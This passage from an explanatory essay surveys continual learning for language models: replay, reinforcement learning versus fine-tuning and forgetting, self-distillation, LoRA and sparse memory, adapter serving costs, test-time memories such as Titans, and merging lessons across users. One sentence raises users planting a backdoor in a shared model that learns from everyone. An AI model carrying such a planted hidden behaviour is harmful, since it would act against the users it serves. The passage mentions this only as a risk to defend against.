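Unprompted samples mostly contain what a model writes most often. A rule about one firm's train tickets would rarely appear in them, so this kind of replay should protect general abilities better than it protects individual lessons. Developers can steer the samples to some extent with prompts. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from Nvidia's openly published Nemotron 3 Super. To preserve chat and instruction-following abilities, its developers mixed Nemotron's original training data with the unmodified model's answers to chat and instruction-following prompts. Self-generated text doesn't entirely remove the privacy problem either, since a model that has memorised a user's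 data may reproduce it in a sample.

### Training on the model's own outputs

On-policy training can reduce forgetting without any old data. *RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and in a robot model that learned to pick up a can. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. The language models' scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell much more with supervised fine-tuning, especially when the models learned mathematics.

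The explanation offered is that forgetting follows the distance between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task:

distance = average over new-task prompts of KL (original model ‖ trained model)

To test this, the researchers used a small network that looks at a handwritten digit and must name any digit that is even if the picture is even, or odd if it is odd. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network gives a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so the network can drop the odd ones and keep the ratio between the others, ending at 0.75 and 0.25. In supervised fine-tuning, the labels might say "8" every time. Both networks would then be perfect, but their distances from the original differ greatly:

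reinforcement learning: log (1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.22

labels that always say "8": log (1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.61

These figures use KL(trained ‖ original). The paper uses the same direction in its proof that, under idealised conditions, a policy gradient leads to the perfect policy closest to the original. The opposite direction, KL(original ‖ trained), predicted forgetting slightly better.

In the digit experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure. The researchers also identified the correct labels closest to the original network's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting by staying close to the original network rather than by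 using rewards. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for only 71 per cent of the variation.

Reinforcement learning seems to stay close to the original model because it uses on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained. In another test, the researchers trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and it forgot roughly as little as with full reinforcement learning. An off-policy method that penalised wrong answers caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the benefit to on-policy data, but finds that approximately on-policy data is enough. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model regenerated after each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, and this takes less computation than generating new answers for every update.

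The two-weight model shows that distance on the new task cannot be the whole cause of forgetting. The weights (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the same answer to B, so they are equally far from the original on the new task, but only (0, 1) forgets A. The law in *RL's Razor* must therefore describe how these networks usually change, and the paper says the mechanism is still unexplained. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for a mechanism inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model science questions faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits behind its old abilities. The KL divergence did not fully predict the forgetting.

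Luo and colleagues prove a bound that uses the old task instead:

change in average old-task reward ≤ reward range × √(answer length × average KL per token on the old task ÷ 2)

For answers of 200 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, an average KL of 0.0001 per token on the old prompts guarantees that average reward on them falls by at most 10 percentage points. Calculating this KL directly requires the old prompts, so *RL's Razor* measures distance on the new ones. The two measures should agree when the old and new tasks are similar.

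Their five-task experiment is also the clearest challenge to the idea that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. The fall from 70.07 to 55.93 per cent occurred under on-policy reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning caused a larger fall, from 62.77 to 40.30, so the ranking in *RL's Razor* held even though the losses were large. Luo and colleagues suspect that earlier studies used tasks that were too old or too narrow, some of which may have been in the models' original training data. They also tested the usual KL penalty, which developers compute on the new task. With the 4-billion-weight model and the GRPO method, the penalty raised the final average from 48.46 to 52.15 per cent, but the benefit was not consistent across model sizes and the penalty made new tasks harder to learn.

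Results for robots are more favourable. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), models that turn images and instructions into movements learned tasks one after another by reinforcement learning with little forgetting. Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting.

A model can forget during reinforcement learning even when the set of problems never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that methods such as GRPO compare several answers to the same problem, so a problem the model always solves produces no gradient. Updates from other problems can then damage the model's ability to solve it. If the model stops producing correct answers to that problem altogether, it has none to relearn from.

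To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues collected successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh models on them, in their original order or shuffled. They measured the gap between a model's best score on each problem and its final score. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming, the gap was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with shuffling. Replaying earlier successes reduced the gap in all six combinations of model and subject, though the final score for a single attempt fell in three of them. Replay also reduced forgetting in actual reinforcement learning, and final scores were similar or better.

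### Does self-distillation have the same advantage?

Self-distillation can also be on-policy, and it needs no reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show the teacher an expert's worked example for each task and train the student to match the teacher on answers the student writes itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine in turn, and kept each skill while it learned the next. With supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next.

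Given an example, the teacher solved all the tool-use problems, compared with 42 per cent without one. It was also closer to the original model than a model fine-tuned on the examples, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. This fits *RL's Razor*, although the method still caused some loss of earlier abilities. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns in context. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse than with supervised fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did better by four and seven points respectively.

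Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the 7-billion-weight model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Self-distillation got 89 per cent of direct questions fully right, compared with 80 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. In O'Neill and colleagues' test with twenty facts, supervised fine-tuning on varied examples did better. Their model was smaller and learned one fact at a time, while Shenfeld and colleagues trained on all the articles together. Self-distillation may therefore suit a batch of new knowledge better than facts learned one at a time.

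*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) later found that SDPO, the method Kleine Buening and colleagues used on users' replies, specialised a model strongly but was fragile in continual learning. The paper separates the use of on-policy data from the way training turns that data into updates. SDPO trains on the model's own answers, but its updates are not automatically as conservative as those of reinforcement learning.

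Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. After self-distillation from a teacher that could see the full solution, all five models did worse on competition mathematics, by up to 17 per cent of their original score. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 59.1 to 53.4 per cent. Because the teacher could see the solution, it gave low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which models use when they begin to reconsider. The trained models learned to use these words less and reasoned more briefly, even though they had no solution to rely on.

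Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution. A larger teacher that saw no solution improved a student with 1.7 billion weights, so on-policy distillation itself did not cause the damage. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that self-distillation mostly preserved a thinking model's long reasoning, but they tested the model on the medical questions it was learning, whereas Kaur and colleagues let models use almost 39,000 tokens on difficult mathematics. A user's correction often contains the right answer too, so training on corrections might also teach a model to stop checking its work, though none of these studies tested this.

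There is also evidence that on-policy data is unnecessary. In *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026), a method called grafting beat on-policy self-distillation on both new and old tasks, whether the model was trained on expert solutions, its own successes or new facts. Grafting also doesn't require generating fresh answers during training. This is encouraging for learning from use, because past conversations become off-policy as soon as the model changes.

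### Letting only a few weights change

An adapter limits forgetting by limiting the form of the update. Take a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves it fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new matrix = old matrix + scale × (4,096 × r matrix) × (r × 4,096 matrix)

The number r is the rank. At rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as the original matrix contains. The update can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions, which limits both what the model can learn from the update and what the update can damage.

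*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) measured both learning and forgetting in Llama-2-7B, an early open-weight model. The table compares training a high-rank adapter (rank 256) with training all the weights. New skill is the best score in programming or mathematics, and old abilities are the average score, late in training, on three tests of common sense and science.

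| Training material | New skill, LoRA | New skill, all weights | Old abilities, LoRA | Old abilities, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

The adapter clearly reduced the forgetting of old abilities when the model learned from code. On the mathematical web pages, it learned far less and prevented almost no forgetting. Adapters with lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less, so the rank mainly controls how much the model changes.

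Later comparisons are mixed. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), adapters forgot less even when they had learned the new task equally well, but they could forget more at high learning rates. In Marek and colleagues' test with mathematical text, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and also forgot more. A developer can restore the original model by switching the adapter off, but this also removes what it learned.

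Sparse memory fine-tuning restricts the update much further. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) worked at Meta with a model of 1.3 billion weights. A table of a million slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers, replaces one of the model's ordinary layers. For each token, the model does four separate lookups and reads only the 32 best-matching slots in each. Learning a new fact should therefore require changing only a few slots.

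Some slots help with grammar or other general purposes, and changing them would cause forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words:

score = share of this batch's reads that go to the slot × log [ ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

The method gives a memory slot a higher score if it is read often for a new fact but used in few of 1,000 background batches of general text. Suppose two slots each receive 0.4 per cent of the reads for a new fact. If 900 background batches use the first slot, its score is 0.004 × log (1,001 ÷ 901), or about 0.0004. If only nine use the second, its score is about 0.018, more than forty times as high. Training changes the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else fixed.

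"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" describes an experiment in which a model learned 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, with paraphrases of each. Its score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89 per cent after training all the weights, 71 per cent with LoRA and 11 per cent with sparse memory. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. Changing every memory slot that the model had read still caused serious forgetting, so it is essential to change only selected slots.

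This is one of the best measured trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the method requires a memory table, which Lin and colleagues included from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds such tables to already trained models and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. Both studies taught facts, and it is unclear whether a few rarely used slots could also hold a preference for a casual tone, which affects almost every sentence.

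### Freezing old lessons does not preserve them

It seems natural to give each lesson its own new weights and freeze them before the next lesson. The two-weight model shows why this can fail. Freeze w1 and w2 at (1, 1), which solves task A, and add a third weight that also reads x1:

answer = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + w3 × x1

Training on B changes w3 from 0 to −1, which lowers the answer to B to 0. The answer to A falls from 2 to 1, as it did when w1 could change. The old weights haven't changed, but A's input now also passes through the new weight.

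Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), at ByteDance and Zhejiang University, measured the same effect in a language model. In *Cortex*, they taught Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 50 changed facts in sequence. For each fact, the model wrote questions that the fact might help to answer, then answered them with the fact in its context window. The researchers then used self-distillation to train a small set of new weights to reproduce those answers without the fact in context, keeping all earlier weights frozen. They tried low-rank additions to existing matrices, like those in LoRA, and a "structural" version that adds new units to the network's layers.

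Without replay of the earlier questions, accuracy on a fact after 25 later edits was 40.5 per cent for the structural version and 8.0 per cent for the low-rank version. With replay, both stayed above 96 per cent. The runs without replay still rehearsed a few general questions with each edit, so general rehearsal was not enough to protect the individual facts.

With replay, the structural version forgot little over the full sequence. After all 50 edits, it kept 88.9 per cent of the improvement that the facts had produced in context, compared with 91.3 per cent immediately after each edit, and 99.8 per cent of the original model's performance on general knowledge and mathematics. O'Neill and colleagues' smaller model, trained without replay, had lost almost a quarter of its general score after only twenty facts. However, the structural version answered only 49.4 per cent of questions correctly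 when they required a further inference from a changed fact, compared with 95.3 per cent of direct questions.

Zhang and colleagues store only the earlier questions. Before each update, the current model answers them again, and it is then trained to keep giving those answers. For the bookkeeper, the developer could keep the question "How does this firm book train tickets?" and delete the receipts and the original correction. This is better for privacy, although questions can also reveal something about a business. But if the model has begun to answer an old question wrongly, replay will preserve the mistake, a risk that the experiment with 50 valid facts could not reveal.

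### From a few tasks to a long stream

Most of the evidence covers short sequences of training tasks. *RL's Razor* and the LoRA comparisons each trained a model on one new task and then measured the damage. Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills, and Luo and colleagues taught five. A system that updates a model every five hours, as Cursor's does, makes about 1,750 updates a year. Over that many updates, losses too small to notice in a short experiment could become serious. If each update destroyed 0.1 per cent of what remained of an ability, three updates would remove 0.3 per cent of the original ability and 1,000 would remove 63 per cent.

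Even fifty updates may be too few to separate a good method from a poor one. After fifty updates in the Cortex experiment, the structural version kept 99.8 per cent of general performance and the low-rank version kept 97.2 per cent. If these losses compounded at the same rate, the structural version would keep 96 per cent after 1,000 updates and the low-rank version only 57 per cent.

Forgetting can slow as tasks accumulate, though. *STABLE* (2026) tests a method that limits how far a model may drift during each task from its weights at the end of the previous one. Over 100 image-recognition tasks, average forgetting was 4.15 per cent after 10 tasks, 8.63 per cent after 50 and 9.88 per cent after 100. The oldest tasks were forgotten no more than those in the middle. But these tasks all involved recognising images, while a language model has many different abilities to lose. Limiting how far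 weights move doesn't always work this well. *In-Cell Learning* confines each weight to a narrow range, and in a sequence of four updates the first task kept only 31 per cent of its recall.

Among methods for language models, sparse memory fine-tuning has been tested on the longest sequence, 1,000 facts, and the model's score on the taught facts kept rising as it learned more of them. The model still lost 11 per cent on Natural Questions, and a year of use could bring many more than 1,000 lessons. In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to track what models retain through successive edits. Across models and editing methods, they found a recurring tension between retaining facts over time and applying them well to new questions.

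Replay has the strongest results for keeping individual lessons, but the amount of replay needed grows with the number of lessons. If each update replays 100 old questions, it can cover each of 50 lessons twice. With 10,000 lessons, each would come up about once in 100 updates, and nobody has shown that this is frequent enough to retain them.

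## Where the learned change is stored and what it costs

Even with a training method that causes no forgetting, a developer has to decide whose model a lesson should change. If the bookkeeper's correction goes into a model that everyone uses, it also affects thousands of firms that book train tickets differently. Storing it in weights that only the bookkeeper uses means a colleague has to give the same correction again. Serving the same weights to many people is also far cheaper than serving different weights to each of them.

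| Where the change goes | Who benefits from a lesson | Whom a bad lesson can harm | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Every user | Every user | Lowest, because all requests use the same weights |
| A separate copy for each organisation | That organisation | That organisation | A full set of weights each, efficient only with heavy traffic |
| An adapter for each user or team | That user or team | That user or team | A small set of weights each, plus extra work on every request |
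| A trainable memory inside the network | The person whose text the model is reading, usually for one session | The same person | Separate memory weights for each conversation, plus updates during reading |

Cursor's Tab and Composer use a shared model, which can learn from all users but also spreads mistakes to all of them. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel asks how a developer would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden harmful behaviour, in a model that learns from all of them.

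### Why a shared model is cheap to run

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and multiply them by the numbers that represent the text. With only one conversation, fetching takes far longer than multiplying. Companies therefore run many conversations together in a batch, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for the next token in every conversation.

Suppose a chip can do 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one weight. It then needs about 300 conversations at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A sparse model needs more, because each token uses only some of the weights and different conversations use different ones. If each token uses an eighth of them:

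300 ÷ (1 ÷ 8) = 2,400 conversations

These round numbers are illustrative, but they match the scale of Patel's own rough estimate. He estimates that DeepSeek V3, a sparse Chinese model, needs a batch of more than 2,400 sequences to run efficiently. An individual with a private copy of such a model might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. Patel concludes that private copies favour big organisations, whose staff and agents can fill a batch. Even a company with 2,400 employees might not fill one, since all of them would have to be generating text at once.

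Copies also take up a lot of memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model the size of Composer 2, with 1.04 trillion weights, needs about 2 terabytes, so a hundred customers with their own copies would need about 200 terabytes. Cursor sends only the changed weights, which reduces the data in each update, but the chips still need all the weights to run the model.

Patel expects a commercial cost too, because a model that has learned a company's ways would be hard to leave. Changing supplier would mean starting again with a model that knows nothing about the company. He thinks this would let suppliers charge more, and that they might offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions.

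### The cost of an adapter

Patel's calculation applies to changes in the full set of weights. An adapter is much smaller, as the earlier LoRA example shows when the rank is 32:

original matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers

adapter: (4,096 × 32) + (32 × 4,096) = 262,144 numbers, or about 1.6 per cent

For a square matrix, the share is twice the rank divided by the width, so it shrinks as models get wider. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the storage needed for many users as:

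total storage = size of the base model + number of adapters × size of one adapter

A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If the 1.6 per cent ratio held throughout, an adapter would take 0.25 gigabytes. One shared model and adapters for a thousand users would then take 266 gigabytes, compared with 16,000 for a thousand full copies.

A developer can add an adapter's numbers to the base model's weights, so that the adapter adds no computation when the model runs. But a base model can hold only one user's merged adapter at a time, so, as *CaraServe* (2024) points out, serving many users this way again requires a full copy of the model for each. *S-LoRA* (2023) keeps the adapters separate. The system runs the base model once for the whole batch, computes each adapter's contribution for its own user's tokens, and adds the two results. Users can therefore share the batched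 computation on the large matrices even though their adapters differ. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from a single A100 graphics chip.

Those thousands of people shared 25 adapters, however. If everyone has their own, the chip has to fetch each adapter for a single conversation. Sixty-four adapters of the size above contain as many numbers as the original matrix. In a batch of 300 users, the chip would fetch:

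shared model: 1 matrix

adapter for each user: 1 + (300 × 1.6 per cent) ≈ 5.7 matrices' worth

copy for each user: 300 matrices

By this rough measure, personal adapters require fetching about six times as much data as a shared model and about a fiftieth as much as separate copies of the model. Lowering the adapters' rank would narrow the gap with the shared model.

Tests of real systems also show that adapters can substantially reduce the number of requests a system handles. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) dropped each adapter partway through an answer and let the base model finish. Their system handled up to 3.02 times as many requests as a standard one, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.89 per cent of its original value. The method worked on four tasks, but it may work less well for a preference about tone, which has to last until the final sentence.

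External memory also uses space on the chip, since the model has to keep a KV cache for any notes it loads. A rank-32 adapter on all the large matrices of Llama 3 70B would have about 414 million numbers and take up about 830 megabytes. The KV cache takes 320 KB per token, so the adapter would use as much memory as about 2,500 tokens of notes. It would save memory only if it replaced several pages of text, which rules out the bookkeeper's one-sentence rule.

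Adapters that change every day also need software that can replace them while the service is running. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) compares the main serving programs as documented in late November. SGLang can load and unload adapters at any time, whereas KServe loads them only at start-up. llama.cpp can use a different adapter for each request but does not batch requests that use different ones, so it loses the main saving. If a developer also keeps updating the shared model, each adapter runs on weights it wasn't trained with and may eventually need retraining.

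Engram, a start-up, trains adapters for whole teams. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, led the LoRA and sparse-memory studies described earlier. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they say that teams are easier to start with than individuals because teams have years of better-organized documents. They also argue against one shared model because different people and companies want the same task done in conflicting ways. Engram needs direct access to a model's weights, so it works most easily with open models.

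Biderman says an adapted model can answer a question in 100 tokens when the best frontier models would need 100,000, because it doesn't have to search for and reread documents. This is a company's description of its own best cases, and no published measurements support it. He also concedes that some knowledge should stay outside the weights, because many facts about a company change all the time and are hard to keep current in them.

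The bookkeeper's rule belongs to the whole firm, so a team adapter would suit it. A preference for short answers should go in a personal adapter, or everyone in the office will get short answers.

### Memories that learn while they read

Some researchers build the learning into the network itself, so that certain weights change as the model reads, without a separate training run. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, place a small neural network inside a language model to serve as its long-term memory. For each token, fixed layers compute a key and a value, much as they do for the KV cache. The memory then learns to produce the value when it receives the key:

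loss = (memory's output for the key − value)²

A large gradient means that the memory predicted the value badly, which the researchers call surprise. The update is:

change = η × previous change − θ × gradient

new memory weights = (1 − α) × old memory weights + change

Here θ is the learning rate. The number η sets how much of the previous change carries over, so that the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising passage, and α sets how much of the old memory fades. The model computes all three from the text it is reading, using rules it learned in its original training.

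If a memory has one weight, which starts at 0, a token with key 1 and value 2 produces a gradient of 2 × (0 − 2) = −4. With θ at 0.25 and the other two numbers at 0, the weight rises to 1. If the same token repeats, the gradient is only −2 and the weight rises to 1.5, so familiar material changes the memory less. If α is then 0.1, a token that causes no surprise reduces the weight to 1.35.

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights. In a test of finding a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, the best versions succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time, while Mamba2, another design with a fixed-size memory, never did. Removing fading from the memory module lowered its score on long texts from 92.7 to 85.6 per cent. According to *Titans Revisited* (2025), the original work was difficult to reproduce because it came without code and left several design choices unclear.

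Three of the same Google researchers and a colleague developed the idea further. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, point out that a standard model has only two speeds of learning. Attention adapts to every new token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's knowledge, never change after training. Their HOPE model fills the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals:

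new block weights = old block weights − sum over the last C tokens of (learning rate × gradient)

Each block updates at its own interval, C. Over 100,000 tokens, a block with an interval of 500 tokens updates 200 times, and one with an interval of 10,000 tokens updates ten times. When a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still store it. HOPE also contains a version of the Titans memory that learns to adjust its own keys, values and learning rates as it processes text.

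Behrouz and colleagues gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and asked them to translate into English. Ordinary in-context learning did far worse than with only one language. A HOPE model with three extra levels of memory almost matched in-context learning's single-language results. In a separate test, another HOPE model, fine-tuned for the task, could still answer questions that depended on facts scattered through 10 million tokens.

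HOPE is weaker than a standard transformer at exact recall. Among models trained from scratch, it scored 41.9 on one test of extracting details from documents, while the transformer scored 67.3. A variant that kept ordinary attention and added the multi-speed blocks roughly matched a transformer at finding hidden items, so the blocks seem most useful as an addition to attention.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. The model reads about a thousand tokens, computes its average prediction loss over them, and makes one ordinary gradient update from that average.

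Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a fixed layer that preserves what the model already knew. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the changed weights have to store anything earlier. The original training optimizes the starting weights to work well after these updates.

With 3 billion weights, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. It had part of this advantage before its first update, so better storage can't explain all of it. The model read 2.7 times as fast as the transformer at 128,000 tokens, but training on short texts was 3.4 times slower.

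In texts of 128,000 tokens, the model found a hidden passkey 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for full attention. Its attention window covered 8,000 tokens, or 6.25 per cent of the text. At 64,000 tokens, the window covered 12.5 per cent and the model succeeded 13 per cent of the time. Evidently the model found the passkey only when it was inside the window, and the changed weights retained nothing usable. Tandon and colleagues expected this because they designed the method to compress text and drop details that look irrelevant. Poor recall is not inevitable, since a later design, in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), found the passkey over 90 per cent of the time in texts eight times as long as those it trained on.

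Titans, HOPE and the end-to-end method compress whatever text they read, and their training signal comes from that text, not from human feedback. If the text includes the bookkeeper's correction, the correction affects the weights like any other sentence, and the update rule does not treat it as more authoritative than the mistake it corrects.

The learning is also normally temporary. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model has learned disappears with the context. A developer could save the changed weights for each user, but they take up a lot of space. In Tandon and colleagues' model with 760 million weights, 88 million change during reading, or almost 12 per cent, so the saved weights of nine users would take up more space than the whole model. Each live conversation also needs its own version of the changed weights, which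 reduces the benefit of batching.

*Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) comes closer to human direction. Its system takes a document and a plain-language instruction, such as to learn when nurses refer a patient to a doctor but ignore drug doses. It stores what it learns in a bank of memory vectors that the model uses later, and leaves the core weights fixed. The system followed kinds of instructions that were not in its training, and was better than retrieval at ignoring what it should not learn. The results show that people could steer such a memory, but the researchers generated the instructions for their main tests automatically, so it is still unclear how well people would do it.

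### Consolidation on a schedule

A model can also keep what it learns in its context window at first and move it into the weights later. The standard method is context distillation, which is self-distillation from a text longer than a user's reply, such as a manual, a set of notes or a long work session. The developer needs questions on which to compare the model with and without the text, and early work assumed that someone would supply them.

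In Cortex, the model writes the questions itself, as it did for the 50 changed facts. The new weights go into the feed-forward layers, and the loss compares the model's internal states as well as its outputs:

loss = β × KL (with the text ‖ without it) + α × average squared difference between internal states

The numbers α and β set the balance between the two parts. Zhang and colleagues then merge the new weights into the model, so it needs no separate adapter when it runs. The version that adds new units, however, makes the model larger, by 0.74 million parameters per fact in the 50-fact experiment. At that rate, 10,000 facts would add 7.4 billion parameters to a model that started with about 14 billion.

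Cortex worked well for teaching new programming tools but poorly for customer service. Zhang and colleagues summarised lessons from practice sessions on airline and retail requests, then tested GPT-OSS-20B on new ones. The model succeeded 60.3 per cent of the time without the lessons and 64.7 per cent with them in its context. After consolidation, the version with new units succeeded 62.0 per cent of the time and the low-rank version 56.3 per cent, which was below the score without lessons. Programs decided which practice sessions had succeeded, so the experiment used no human feedback.

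Like other forms of self-distillation, this method can preserve only what the model could already do in context. That limit matters for Patel's saxophone argument, because if no set of notes lets a beginner play, distilling those notes into the weights won't help either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that experience that can't be conveyed in text may need a different method.

Patel imagines a version of consolidation for late 2027 in which an AI works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the base model distils everything the AI learned that week. One rating for a whole week is very little human feedback, since a satisfied user may approve good work that included several wrong assumptions, all of which would go into the weights.

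### Practice in imagined situations

Patel calls his more speculative proposal dreaming. A model would build simulations of the work it does for a particular user, try different approaches in them, and train on what succeeds. This would use a lot of computing power to make up for scarce experience. In another Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he cites EfficientZero as a precedent, a game-playing system that simulated dozens of games internally for each step of the real one. Patel says that after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner.

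Patel concedes that an office is much harder to simulate than a game. A bookkeeping model could invent a thousand receipts and practise sorting them, but the simulation would need a rule for whether taxis count as client costs, and only the firm knows that rule. If the simulation used the wrong one, the model would practise the mistake a thousand times. Practice is safer for skills with an independent check, such as making the totals agree.

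The word "dreaming" can also describe software that reorganises text notes between sessions. Patel mentions an upcoming feature of that name in leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and guesses that it mostly writes notes in Markdown, a simple text format. If he is right, the feature improves external memory without changing the weights. Engram's founders use the comparison with dreams for something closer to Patel's proposal, in which a model stops work for a while to experiment with what it can do.

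### Combining what many users taught

Private copies and adapters keep lessons separate, so one firm's discoveries don't help anyone else. Patel expects developers to pool these changes into the main model. He gives no method for doing this, but says it will be solved in time, though it may be harder than updating one user's weights.

The two-weight model shows the difficulty. It starts at (1, 1) and correctly answers 2 when the input is (1, 1). One user teaches a copy to answer 0 to (1, 0), which moves its weights to (0, 1). Another teaches a second copy to answer 0 to (0, 1), which moves its weights to (1, 0). The developer could average the copies or add both changes to the original:

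average of the copies: (0.5, 0.5)

both changes added: (0, 0)

The averaged model answers 0.5 to each user's question, so it has learned only half of each lesson. With a thousand users, a lesson that only one of them taught would shrink to a thousandth of its full effect. Adding the changes preserves both lessons in full, but the model then answers 0 instead of 2 to the original question.

Another problem with adapters is that their sum may no longer be low-rank. Adding 128 adapters of rank 32 can produce a change of rank 4,096, the highest possible for a matrix 4,096 wide. The developer then has to store a full matrix or discard part of what the users taught.

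More accurate calculations would not settle which lessons belong in the shared model. Two firms that book train tickets differently could still share a more general lesson, such as asking a new client who pays for travel. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which local experience becomes general knowledge for future shared models. They leave open how to extract that experience from ongoing work and check that it is sound.

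## Experiments that compare weight updates with external memory

External memory and weight updates can store the same lesson. In 2026, several groups compared them by giving one model a stream of work, letting it learn in both ways and measuring which helped more. Two of the groups used models of almost the same size but got opposite results. External memory helped far more than weight updates in one experiment and didn't help at all in the other.

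### Replaying old attempts

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The model had to fix 22 bugs in a Python library, complete 21 jobs in a simulated set of apps and files, make 22 measurements in a text-based science laboratory, and correct 44 faulty queries to one financial database. Tasks in the same environment have a lot in common, such as how the code is organised or which commands an app accepts, so an agent that learns from earlier tasks should do better on later ones.

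The agent made 16 scored attempts at each task and then learned from them. Next it made 16 unscored attempts (32 with self-distillation) and learned from those too before moving to the next task. Its score on a task therefore depends on what it learned from previous tasks, not from that one. The researchers ran each environment with five task orders.

Their very simple external memory saved complete records of earlier attempts, including the environment's responses and the final result, and loaded them into the context window until they filled about 76,000 tokens. Its four versions differed in whether failed attempts could stay and in what happened when the space ran out. For weight updates, the researchers trained an adapter with SDPO or with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. Its memory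 results come from the version that did best on average, which kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding more when it was full.

| Environment | No learning | SDPO | GRPO | Memory | Memory and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 13.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Apps and files | 57.7 | 44.8 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Laboratory | 15.6 | 19.2 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Financial database | 28.5 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
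| Average | 28.8 | 27.1 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Memory alone added 20.6 points to the average, and GRPO alone added 8.2. The further gain from combining them is much less certain. With this memory, adding GRPO changed the average by −0.6 to +6.7 points, depending on the task order, and lowered the score on apps and files.

GRPO helped most with a memory that kept failed attempts as well as successful ones. It raised the average from 43.5 to 49.8 per cent, with gains in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. Keeping only successful attempts, without any training, raised the average almost as much, to 49.4 per cent. SDPO raised the average with two of the four memories and lowered it with the other two.

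### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

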